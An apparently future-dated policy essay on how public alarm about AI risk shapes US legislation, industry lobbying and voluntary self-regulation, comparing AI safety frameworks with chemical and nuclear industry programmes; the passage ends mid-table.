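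If people react to the prospect of extinction as they did to that of the shock, Hubinger would have caused about as much alarm with an estimate of 1%. People would also accept almost any measure that seemed to address extinction, including one that only reassured them, without asking how much it reduced the odds. But the message experiments suggest that many people instead treat the probability of a strange and distant danger as zero.

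In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that what Sunstein took for errors of calculation often expresses people's values, such as how they feel about business or authority. The objection has some force here, because someone who says that no company should be allowed to gamble with everyone's life hasn't necessarily misjudged a probability. Experts also disagree so widely about the odds that the public has no agreed probability to neglect.

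### A window opens in Congress

Alarm helps a measure only if someone has already prepared it. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described government as three streams that run more or less separately. The first is problems that people want solved, the second is proposals that specialists have been working on, often for years, and the third is politics, which includes elections, public mood and who holds which office. Occasionally the three come together and open a "policy window". This benefits people who already have a proposal and can present it as the answer to whatever has just gone wrong.

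The events of September fit this description well. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal already had a bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. They asked for a vote on it, writing that the recent incidents had removed lingering doubts about what AI agents could do. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bill requiring a human-activated "kill switch". Solender reported that the warnings had renewed interest in such proposals.

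Other senators were drafting a larger bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bipartisan bill might appear within a week. By the next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) was describing arguments over how far it should go. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. The override alone gave supporters of strong state laws a reason to hesitate.

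Congress also had little time. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and John Kennedy had a kill switch bill, but senators said that nothing would advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

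Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Kennedy thought a full AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and that his proposal was the only one that could pass soon. It called for a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. With a few days left, a simple measure that requires little of anyone has an advantage over a better one that needs months of negotiation.

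On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senators leading the talks, had reached a standstill and expected no committee action before the election. The same day, a single Republican objection stopped Senator Mark Warner's bill for mandatory safety reviews before the release of new AI models, just as President Trump was signing a voluntary accord with AI companies. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a full debate or a recorded vote if no senator objects. This works for uncontroversial bills, and Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, noted that two other Warner bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate. For a disputed bill, the request mostly puts an opponent on record, so the objection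 is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for Warner's bill.

Kingdon's critics, among them Gary Mucciaroni, have argued that the streams are less independent than he claimed and that the model explains events better than it predicts them. "Window" is also a loose term. In mid-September, Everett and Gold called the window essentially shut for action before the election. A month later, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it felt wide open. He was worried about a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which he judged much weaker than its main rival in the House. He argued that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. Kingdon had made the more general point that a window can close because people feel they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have.

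### Why majority support was not enough

Large majorities of Americans want mandatory safety standards for AI, but Congress hasn't passed any. California's legislature did pass a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". So a politician can use the charge of false reassurance to stop a binding law as well as to attack an empty promise. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law focused on disclosure.

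The usual explanation for failures like these is low salience. When voters aren't watching, legislators listen to the people who are, such as lobbyists and party leaders. The November midterms offer some support for this, because voters were watching one AI issue, data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community. People who could see the building and vote on it directly got what they wanted. Local campaigners presumably mostly forced votes where opposition was already strong, so 40 out of 41 overstates the national mood. No comparable vote took place on the safety of AI models.

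Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This seems to conflict with the AP Voter Poll reported by PBS News, in which other issues led. The difference is probably that NBC asked voters whether AI mattered, while AP asked them to name the most important issue. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how many of the 56% were thinking about dangerous models. Warner seems to have seen an opportunity in that combination. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, describes him linking his bill on testing models to the fight over data centres in Virginia neighbourhoods.

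Campaigners' preferred explanation is industry money. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. An opposing group, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

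AI super PACs got little for their money in 2026. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million, most of it before November. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a June primary there. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side could claim that voters had settled the argument.

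By Gage's count, the industry side spent $27.9 million and the groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. These figures come from a different tracker than the $79 million figure and don't add up to it. Even so, it is hard to argue that industry outspent its opponents in this election.

Two reports by the writer Molly White can support the opposite case, that tech money has lost its power. White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side these industries backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But about $170 million of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, so the result is mainly about them. White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, also explains that such spending can work without winning close races, because much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them. An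 AI super PAC could similarly stop a bill by making a few members nervous, without this showing in any election result. When the bills stalled in September, nobody yet knew how badly the spending would turn out. By late October, the AI groups were changing tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash, according to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

Competition with China gives opponents of regulation an argument that doesn't depend on money. Johnson said Congress should not smother American innovation, and Trump's "HOAX" post claimed that China's president had promised not to stand in AI's way. But Warner argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country could have stronger safety rules without losing the race. In the dial tests, some conservative men worried that the United States would restrain itself while China carried on, but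 most of them supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives generally were also more worried than liberals about China getting AI chips. Fear of China therefore weakens support for rules on American companies but strengthens support for export controls.

The last obstacle is distrust of whoever would do the regulating. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing it down and banning some systems, and so were people who trusted the government more. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support these measures. These are correlations from an old survey, but they suggest that alarm alone won't persuade somebody who expects the government to regulate badly.

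Engagious heard doubts about regulation from both conservatives and liberals. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Kennedy's kill switch avoids the bureaucracy that conservatives dislike by leaving control with AI company executives, whom hardly anyone trusts either.

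### After the election

Anthony Downs would have expected interest to fade at about this point. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about a problem for some time before the public does. Then an event alarms people, and they become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Gradually they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They grow bored or discouraged, and another issue takes over. For AI, a solution might mean slower products, higher prices or a smaller lead over China, and few politicians discussed those in September.

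It hasn't happened yet. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and opposition to data centres helped shape some of the key races, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. A month later the proposals in Congress were stronger than those in September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three main ones:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
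|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests the models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Control over release** | Government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before each release | Models must meet government standards, and government can block them |

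All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. None would override stronger state laws, although the Senate negotiators had planned in September to do so. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people and let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. But most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem.

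A politician can introduce a bill with little effort or risk, and these bills are a long way from becoming law. Maloy is the only Republican who has formally backed any of them. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not signed on to the new version. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the president has called the danger a hoax. Solender pointed out that the last run of big bipartisan laws followed the January 6 attack and the COVID pandemic. AI has so far produced frightening incidents, but no disaster on that scale.

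Even if attention falls away, its effects may last. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued against Downs on this point in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that a burst of public interest often leaves behind agencies and programmes that keep working for decades after the public has stopped caring. On their view, the new regulator may be the most important feature of the December bills, because it would outlast the alarm. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules such as testing before release, prompted by everyday harms, could later help against catastrophic ones. They also recognise that campaigns might win parental controls or content warnings that calm the public without building anything lasting.

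### Do people prefer measures they can picture?

It seems plausible that alarm favours measures that are easy to imagine. A kill switch is much easier to picture than the security of model weights, the huge set of numbers that make up a trained AI model. Weight security may matter just as much, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, on computers that the developer's kill switch can't reach.

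Some evidence supports the claim. Two separate kill switch bills were circulating in Congress within days of the September warnings, and an "off switch" was the most popular idea in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. A switch also responds directly to the loss of control that Slovic found to be central to dread.

The evidence against vividness as the explanation is at least as good. Quinnipiac found equally high support for independent safety standards, which are hard to picture. Participants in the dial tests liked the kill switch, but they also supported incident reporting, export controls on chips and government testing of AI systems. Those measures are specific but not vivid, so people may simply want a definite rule rather than a vague promise of regulation. The December bills contain many provisions on licensing, liability and evaluation, and no kill switch bill has become law.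 The public's fear also gives people reason to support measures other than the switch, since more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone, and protecting the weights is partly a defence against misuse.

Alarm probably does affect which measures politicians propose in the first week after an incident, when they need something they can explain in a sentence. But none of these experiments shows that the public would reject a technical measure once someone had explained it. To find out, researchers would have to tell only one of two groups about a real incident, describe a kill switch and weight security to both at equal length and equal cost, and see whether the frightened group supported the switch more than the calm group did.

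## Who gains from a measure that reassures

AI companies gain money and politicians gain votes when the public is calmer. So when either announces a safety measure, it makes sense to ask what they would gain if people stopped worrying, and whether they would gain as much if the risk stayed the same. A company may keep customers, staff and investors, prevent a new law, or raise its rivals' costs, while a government is seen to be acting.

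A measure that brings these gains may still improve safety, but the gains suggest how much its maker is likely to do. A company trying to prevent a law, for instance, has good reason to do enough to prevent it and little reason to do more.

### Customers, staff and investors

Customers may be the least important audience for a safety measure, though they are the most obvious one. OpenAI assures businesses that it doesn't train its models on their data by default, and a bank choosing a chatbot will care about that because a leak would hurt the bank. Few customers have a similar reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe that would harm everyone. In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, the political economist Neil Malhotra pointed to evidence that consumers watch prices and don't care much about corporate responsibility. If that is right, companies that volunteer for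 expensive safety work usually have some reason other than customer demand.

A developer may gain from reassuring its own staff. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a resignation like Jacob Coxon's in September 2026 can probably damage a developer more than most outside critics can. The economists de Bettignies and Robinson modelled firms whose employees want to correct social ills. The firm lets them do so and keeps part of the value they create. In some settings of the model, the firm gains by lobbying for bad rules, because correcting social ills is worth more when the law is poor. A developer could therefore employ many sincere safety researchers and still lobby against the public interest.

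The best evidence about investors comes from the American chemical industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how an accident at one firm could lower the share prices of others that had done nothing wrong. This spillover grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after chemical firms set up a joint self-regulation programme. The programme evidently benefited even firms that never had an accident, but the finding doesn't show whether it made accidents less likely or only reassured investors.

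### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Companies can also use voluntary measures to discourage campaigns for regulation. As Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett explain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), people who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby. If an industry improves its behaviour enough beforehand, the law would add too little to justify that effort.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the industry must improve voluntarily to prevent a campaign for a law. Suppose the law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign certain to pass it would cost 30. If the industry does nothing, the campaign is worth running. If the industry volunteers improvements worth 70, the law would add only 30, which is what the campaign costs, so the public would gain nothing by running it. If the campaign has only an even chance of success, the industry can stop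 at 40, because a half chance of gaining the remaining 60 is also worth 30.

Let *L* be the value of the law, *v* the value of the voluntary measure, *C* the cost of a campaign and *p* its chance of success. Campaigning is worthwhile only if *p*(*L* − *v*) is greater than *C*, so the industry can prevent a campaign by volunteering a measure worth *L* − *C*/*p*. If that number is zero or less, the industry doesn't need to volunteer anything. A public that says it is worried but has no organisation and little influence in the legislature is roughly in this position.

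The public doesn't necessarily lose by this. In the first example, people get improvements worth 70 without campaigning. If they had campaigned, they would have been left with the same 70 after paying for the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the costs of political influence are included. They also found that chemical releases fell when membership of conservation groups rose, as the theory predicts if larger groups make a campaign cheaper or more likely to succeed. This evidence is indirect, because places with more members may also have customers and employees who care more about pollution.

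The weak point for AI is the assumption that people know *v*. People can roughly measure a chemical plant's emissions, but they can hardly measure how much a developer's tests reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The public therefore reacts to what it believes the measure is worth, and a persuasive announcement might prevent a law as effectively as a real improvement. So the same motive that can produce substantive measures when outsiders can check the result can produce merely reassuring ones when they can't.

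The threat of a law also depends on how easily a legislature can act. *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014) uses the term "gridlock interval" for the range of policies that a legislature can't agree to change. A firm needs to improve only enough to get inside that range. In the United States Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, the range is probably wide, so AI developers would need to concede little. In Baron's model, activists can push the firm further by making the issue more salient to the constituents of the legislators who hold the decisive votes. Lobbying then becomes more expensive, and the firm regulates itself more instead.

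Even a good voluntary measure may delay a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models boycotts, self-regulation and government rules together, finds that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. How much a delay matters depends on how fast the danger grows. Regulating a stable industry three years late may be tolerable, but AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

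### Does it work on the people who want a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the theory in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. The conservation organisation Audubon helped them reach the activists. The experiments measured whether environmental programmes that firms had joined voluntarily changed people's support for stricter government rules. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation, even the activists and officials, whom one might expect to be harder to satisfy.

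The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A developer hoping to prevent a law therefore has a reason to recruit its competitors, and a company that refuses can weaken the effect for the rest. Malhotra and colleagues think this limits private regulation as a political strategy, because it is hard to get every company to join.

Environmental programmes are an imperfect guide to AI because people have decades of experience with pollution rules, and because opponents in a real campaign would point out the flaws in a modest programme. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey clearly preferred required review of AI models to voluntary review, though just describing safeguards made many of them more willing to accept a local data centre. Voluntary measures probably reduce demand for the harshest rules on AI, but nobody has shown that they reduce it enough to decide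 whether a bill passes.

### How the companies write about safety

If people respond to what they believe a measure is worth, how AI companies describe their safety work matters. De and colleagues studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results and removed irrelevant pages. By July 2025 they had 38 updates on policies, committees and other measures, 28 opinion pieces, and nine guides and research documents. They then used critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading of how language makes someone's power seem legitimate. Two of the researchers listed recurring topics and phrasings in small samples, and one applied the list to the whole collection.

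The companies said they shared responsibility with users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. They also presented themselves as naturally suited to manage the danger. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with its effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough. All three companies described safety as continual testing and adjustment. De and colleagues think this emphasis on uncertainty makes it easier for companies to explain away failures.

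The companies did ask for regulation, but they wanted it to be limited. Anthropic urged governments to act promptly and to make rules "as surgical as possible". Google advised caution about changing liability law, and wanted thorough research to show first that existing law had failed.

A company that wanted to prevent a stricter law would write roughly this way, but so would one that sincerely feared clumsy rules. Google also wrote that some uses of AI could transform society so much that leaving the standards to companies would be undemocratic. De and colleagues interpret even that as a way for Google to keep its authority over ordinary cases. It is hard to see what Google could have written that would count against their interpretation.

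The search terms De and colleagues chose also shaped the result, since one of the seven was "responsibility" and documents found with that word are likely to discuss it. They didn't compare the documents with safety pages from other industries, such as airlines or drug companies, which may read similarly. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive, that they can't generalise from them, and that public documents don't reveal a company's internal practice. They also didn't test how readers reacted. Their most useful finding for an outsider is the vagueness about accountability, because anyone can check a new announcement for it by looking for who is accountable if the measure fails.

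### Burdening rivals

A company may also welcome regulation that burdens its competitors more. An annual audit costs a giant company a tiny share of its revenue but might ruin a start-up. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern now called regulatory capture.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described how such laws find support. Baptists backed bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers backed them because they could sell more on Sundays. The bootleggers profited however sincere the Baptists were, which didn't make the Baptists wrong about drink. An AI company can play both roles, fearing the technology while welcoming what a law would do to its competitors.

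In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, about why AI's progress frightened Clark.

Dario Amodei replied a week later that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for the company.

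The revenue threshold is a good answer to Sacks's accusation, because a law that mostly exempts small companies can hardly crush them. It is a weaker answer to a broader version of the accusation. Anthropic already had a safety framework when California began to require one, so the law probably cost it less than it cost a large rival that had done little. Legislators could also lower the threshold later, and investors in a growing start-up may worry about what happens when its revenue passes the threshold. But an advantage for companies that already do what a law requires isn't evidence of capture, because any good safety law would give careful companies that advantage.

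Anthropic's critics also disagree about what is wrong with the rules it supports. Sacks thought they were too heavy, while Hashim complained that its draft federal bill was too weak. One law could have both faults if it demanded expensive paperwork that made nothing safer, but a critic would have to show this for particular clauses. Questioning motives won't settle the dispute, because opponents of regulation, such as the donors to Leading the Future, also have money at stake. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government.

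Proving capture through fear therefore takes more than showing that a company talks about danger and supports regulation. The accuser also has to identify a rule that burdens competitors more than the danger justifies and give evidence that the company sought that burden, and Sacks did neither in his post.

### Being seen to act

A government benefits as soon as it announces a reassuring measure. Murray Edelman explained why the announcement can be enough in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He argued that regulatory laws often give tangible benefits to organised groups, such as the firms in an industry, while the much larger unorganised public gets a symbol. People see a statute or an agency meant to protect them, feel that someone is dealing with the problem, and stop pressing for action. Few follow what the agency does afterwards. Edelman called the result "quiescence" and used American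 antitrust law as one of his examples.

Politicians can easily gain from AI measures that only reassure, because very few voters can tell a strong testing requirement from a weak one. Enforcing a requirement is also less attractive to politicians than announcing it, because enforcement costs money, annoys companies that might invest elsewhere, and may produce results only after the politician has left office.

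Edelman's theory doesn't easily explain symbolic laws that later become real ones. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 did little to restrain big business in its first decade, but in 1911 the Supreme Court used it to break up Standard Oil. A weak law at least gives later officials something to enforce. The theory is also difficult to test, because the public falls quiet both when a law works and when it only sounds as if it does. Telling the two apart takes a record of results, which the chemical and nuclear industries have but AI doesn't yet.

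### Responsible Care

American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% in a decade. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. Nash notes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

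The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. These specified what firms had to do but not what results they had to achieve. A firm had to keep reducing waste, for example, but it set its own target, and a programme to save office paper could have met the requirement. Firms also assessed their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

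King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's promises with government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Members tended to be large, well-known firms, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. They improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations more slowly.

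The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period, so anyone quoting only that total could have made Responsible Care look successful. The rate of improvement rose after 1990, but among non-members, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to the firms outside it. King and Lenox also suggested that the programme worked as a smoke screen, because outsiders could no longer tell clean members from dirty ones.

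Their finding that members improved more slowly is less secure than their finding that members did no better. It loses statistical significance when the calculation allows for lasting differences between firms, and members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also objected that the original study relied partly on plants' reports of changes in output, where a plant that cut production by a fifth might enter the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They added that firms had chosen whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that affected their pollution.

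Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for that choice by looking at pressure on a firm's other plants. If New Jersey forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more useful for Dow, but the pressure doesn't directly clean up Dow's Louisiana plant. This helps separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Using data on 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they too found that membership did not reduce pollution intensity. In several calculations, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the average plant's progress.

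Responsible Care has a better record on accidents than on emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. Bhopal was an accident, and another one would have been the quickest route to a harsh new law. Members may therefore have worked hard to prevent accidents and much less to cut everyday emissions, which few people noticed. If so, the investors who worried less about spillovers had some reason to. A measure adopted to prevent a law can reduce one risk while doing little about another.

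### The nuclear operators' inspectors

Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Their motive was about as self-interested as the chemical industry's, since another serious accident could have threatened every reactor in the country. This shared risk explains the title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

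INPO sends teams of experts, some borrowed from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn the results in private, and those with poor grades have to face their peers. Rees judged the system highly successful. Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

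Embarrassment didn't always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company soon replaced its leaders. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

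| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Who assessed members** | The members themselves | INPO's inspection teams |
| **Who could punish them** | The association, which had expelled nobody | The NRC, which could close a plant |
| **Competition** | Firms competed for customers | Government regulation limited competition |
| **Lobbying** | The association also defended the industry against regulation | INPO left lobbying to other bodies |

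Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. King and Lenox thought self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge a firm's performance. They also pointed out that chemical firms were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve without changing what the firms do.

Later evidence suggests that an outside check isn't enough by itself. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members across 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a small improvement, but certification doesn't appear to have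 made a large difference. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, publishes its members' performance figures with a warning that it "cannot, and does not, independently verify" them.

INPO was the better system, but it showed the public less than Responsible Care did. It keeps its grades confidential, which makes operators more willing to discuss mistakes but leaves outsiders unable to check its work.

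Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and a disaster at one would hurt them all. Anthropic has compared testing AI with the radiation monitoring and site inspections at nuclear power stations. But AI developers compete fiercely, and no federal regulator has the power to halt their operations as one could close a nuclear plant. The standards body that the leading developers were discussing in September would therefore begin without the regulatory backing that INPO needed at Peach Bottom.

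### When an insincere promise binds

A public promise can sometimes restrain a company that never meant it. The political theorist Jon Elster described "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" in *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), on the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia and Paris in the late eighteenth century. People arguing in public can't easily admit that they favour a rule because it suits them, so they appeal to a principle. If they abandon the principle as soon as it becomes inconvenient, everyone can see that they were serving their own interests. Elster added that a principle which matches the speaker's interests too neatly convinces nobody, so even a hypocrite has to make some concessions.

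Something like this may have happened with AI safety frameworks. Developers that had promised in Seoul to follow their frameworks could not easily argue that doing so was unworkable when California and New York made it a legal duty. The voluntary commitment seems to have helped the laws pass instead of preventing them. It may also have limited what they demanded, since both laws let the companies decide what their frameworks contain.

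Hypocrisy restrains only people who fear exposure more than the consequences of keeping their word. For an AI developer, those consequences could include falling behind a competitor with enormous sums at stake. Developers can also rewrite a promise openly instead of breaking it, as several did when they weakened their commitments to pause. Elster also recognised that an audience can make people stubborn. The delegates in Philadelphia met behind closed doors, which made it easier for them to change their minds. A company that has told the public its model is safe may find it harder to admit that it isn't.

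## First check: what the promise obliges its maker to do

Fear of exposure can hold a company to an insincere promise only if outsiders can tell when the company has broken it. With many safety promises they can't. A developer that promises to consider appropriate measures when a model looks dangerous has ruled out almost nothing. So before looking at a company's conduct, it helps to read the promise itself with six questions in mind:

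1. What will the company do?
2. What event triggers the duty?
3. By when must the company act?
4. Who decides whether the trigger has been met?
5. What happens if the company breaks the promise?
6. Who may change the text, and how?

One bad answer can make a promise weak even if the other answers are good. For example, a firm promise to withdraw dangerous models constrains a company little if the company alone decides which models are dangerous.

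Google DeepMind's framework has a clause that shows what the questions pick up. It concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In version 2.0 the company wrote that it would update a model's safety case through further testing. In version 3.0 it wrote that a safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, picked out the change. The newer clause mentions an act but creates no duty to perform it, and it doesn't identify who does the deeming. A checkable version might read:

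> If anyone shows that a released model will help build a biological weapon despite its safeguards, we will publish a revised safety case within 30 days. An outside testing body, which we name in advance, will decide whether the demonstration counts. If we miss the deadline, we will withdraw the model until we publish the revised case. We will announce and explain any change to this clause 90 days before it takes effect.

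A company could reasonably choose different numbers, but anyone could tell from the dates whether it had kept this promise. The promise's second sentence probably matters most, because without it the company could decide that no demonstration counted.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official record. Like the promises companies made at the White House in 2023, the commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them.

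In one promise that sounds severe, the signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, call this a strong commitment that puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure. The promised action is clear and would be expensive.

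The trigger is much weaker because each company sets its own thresholds, at the point where it would consider a severe risk "intolerable". The signatories agreed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody else has to approve the thresholds. Each company also judges whether its own model has reached them. A company could therefore comply in full by choosing a threshold that no model is likely to reach. A signatory's obligations under the Seoul promise depend almost entirely on the framework it writes afterwards.

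The companies also promised in Seoul to publish that framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document dealt with severe risks in the way the commitments required.

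Zhang and colleagues still put the figure at eight at a conference in June 2026, relying on METR's count from the previous December. Stelling and colleagues, who updated their study after February 2026, named the same six companies. There seems to be no newer count of all twenty, so the figure is about a year old. A company could change it by posting one document.

The promise to publish is modest but easy to check, so it is clear that eight companies fell short of it. It is less clear whether any signatory has broken the far more important promise about intolerable risk.

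### What three developers promise now

The three leading developers answer the questions differently in their frameworks. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns describe the 2025 versions that Stelling and colleagues graded, and the Anthropic column the version that took effect in July 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duty** | Publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and keep up its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, and during development if the capability is "Critical" | Have an adequate safety case before general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level |
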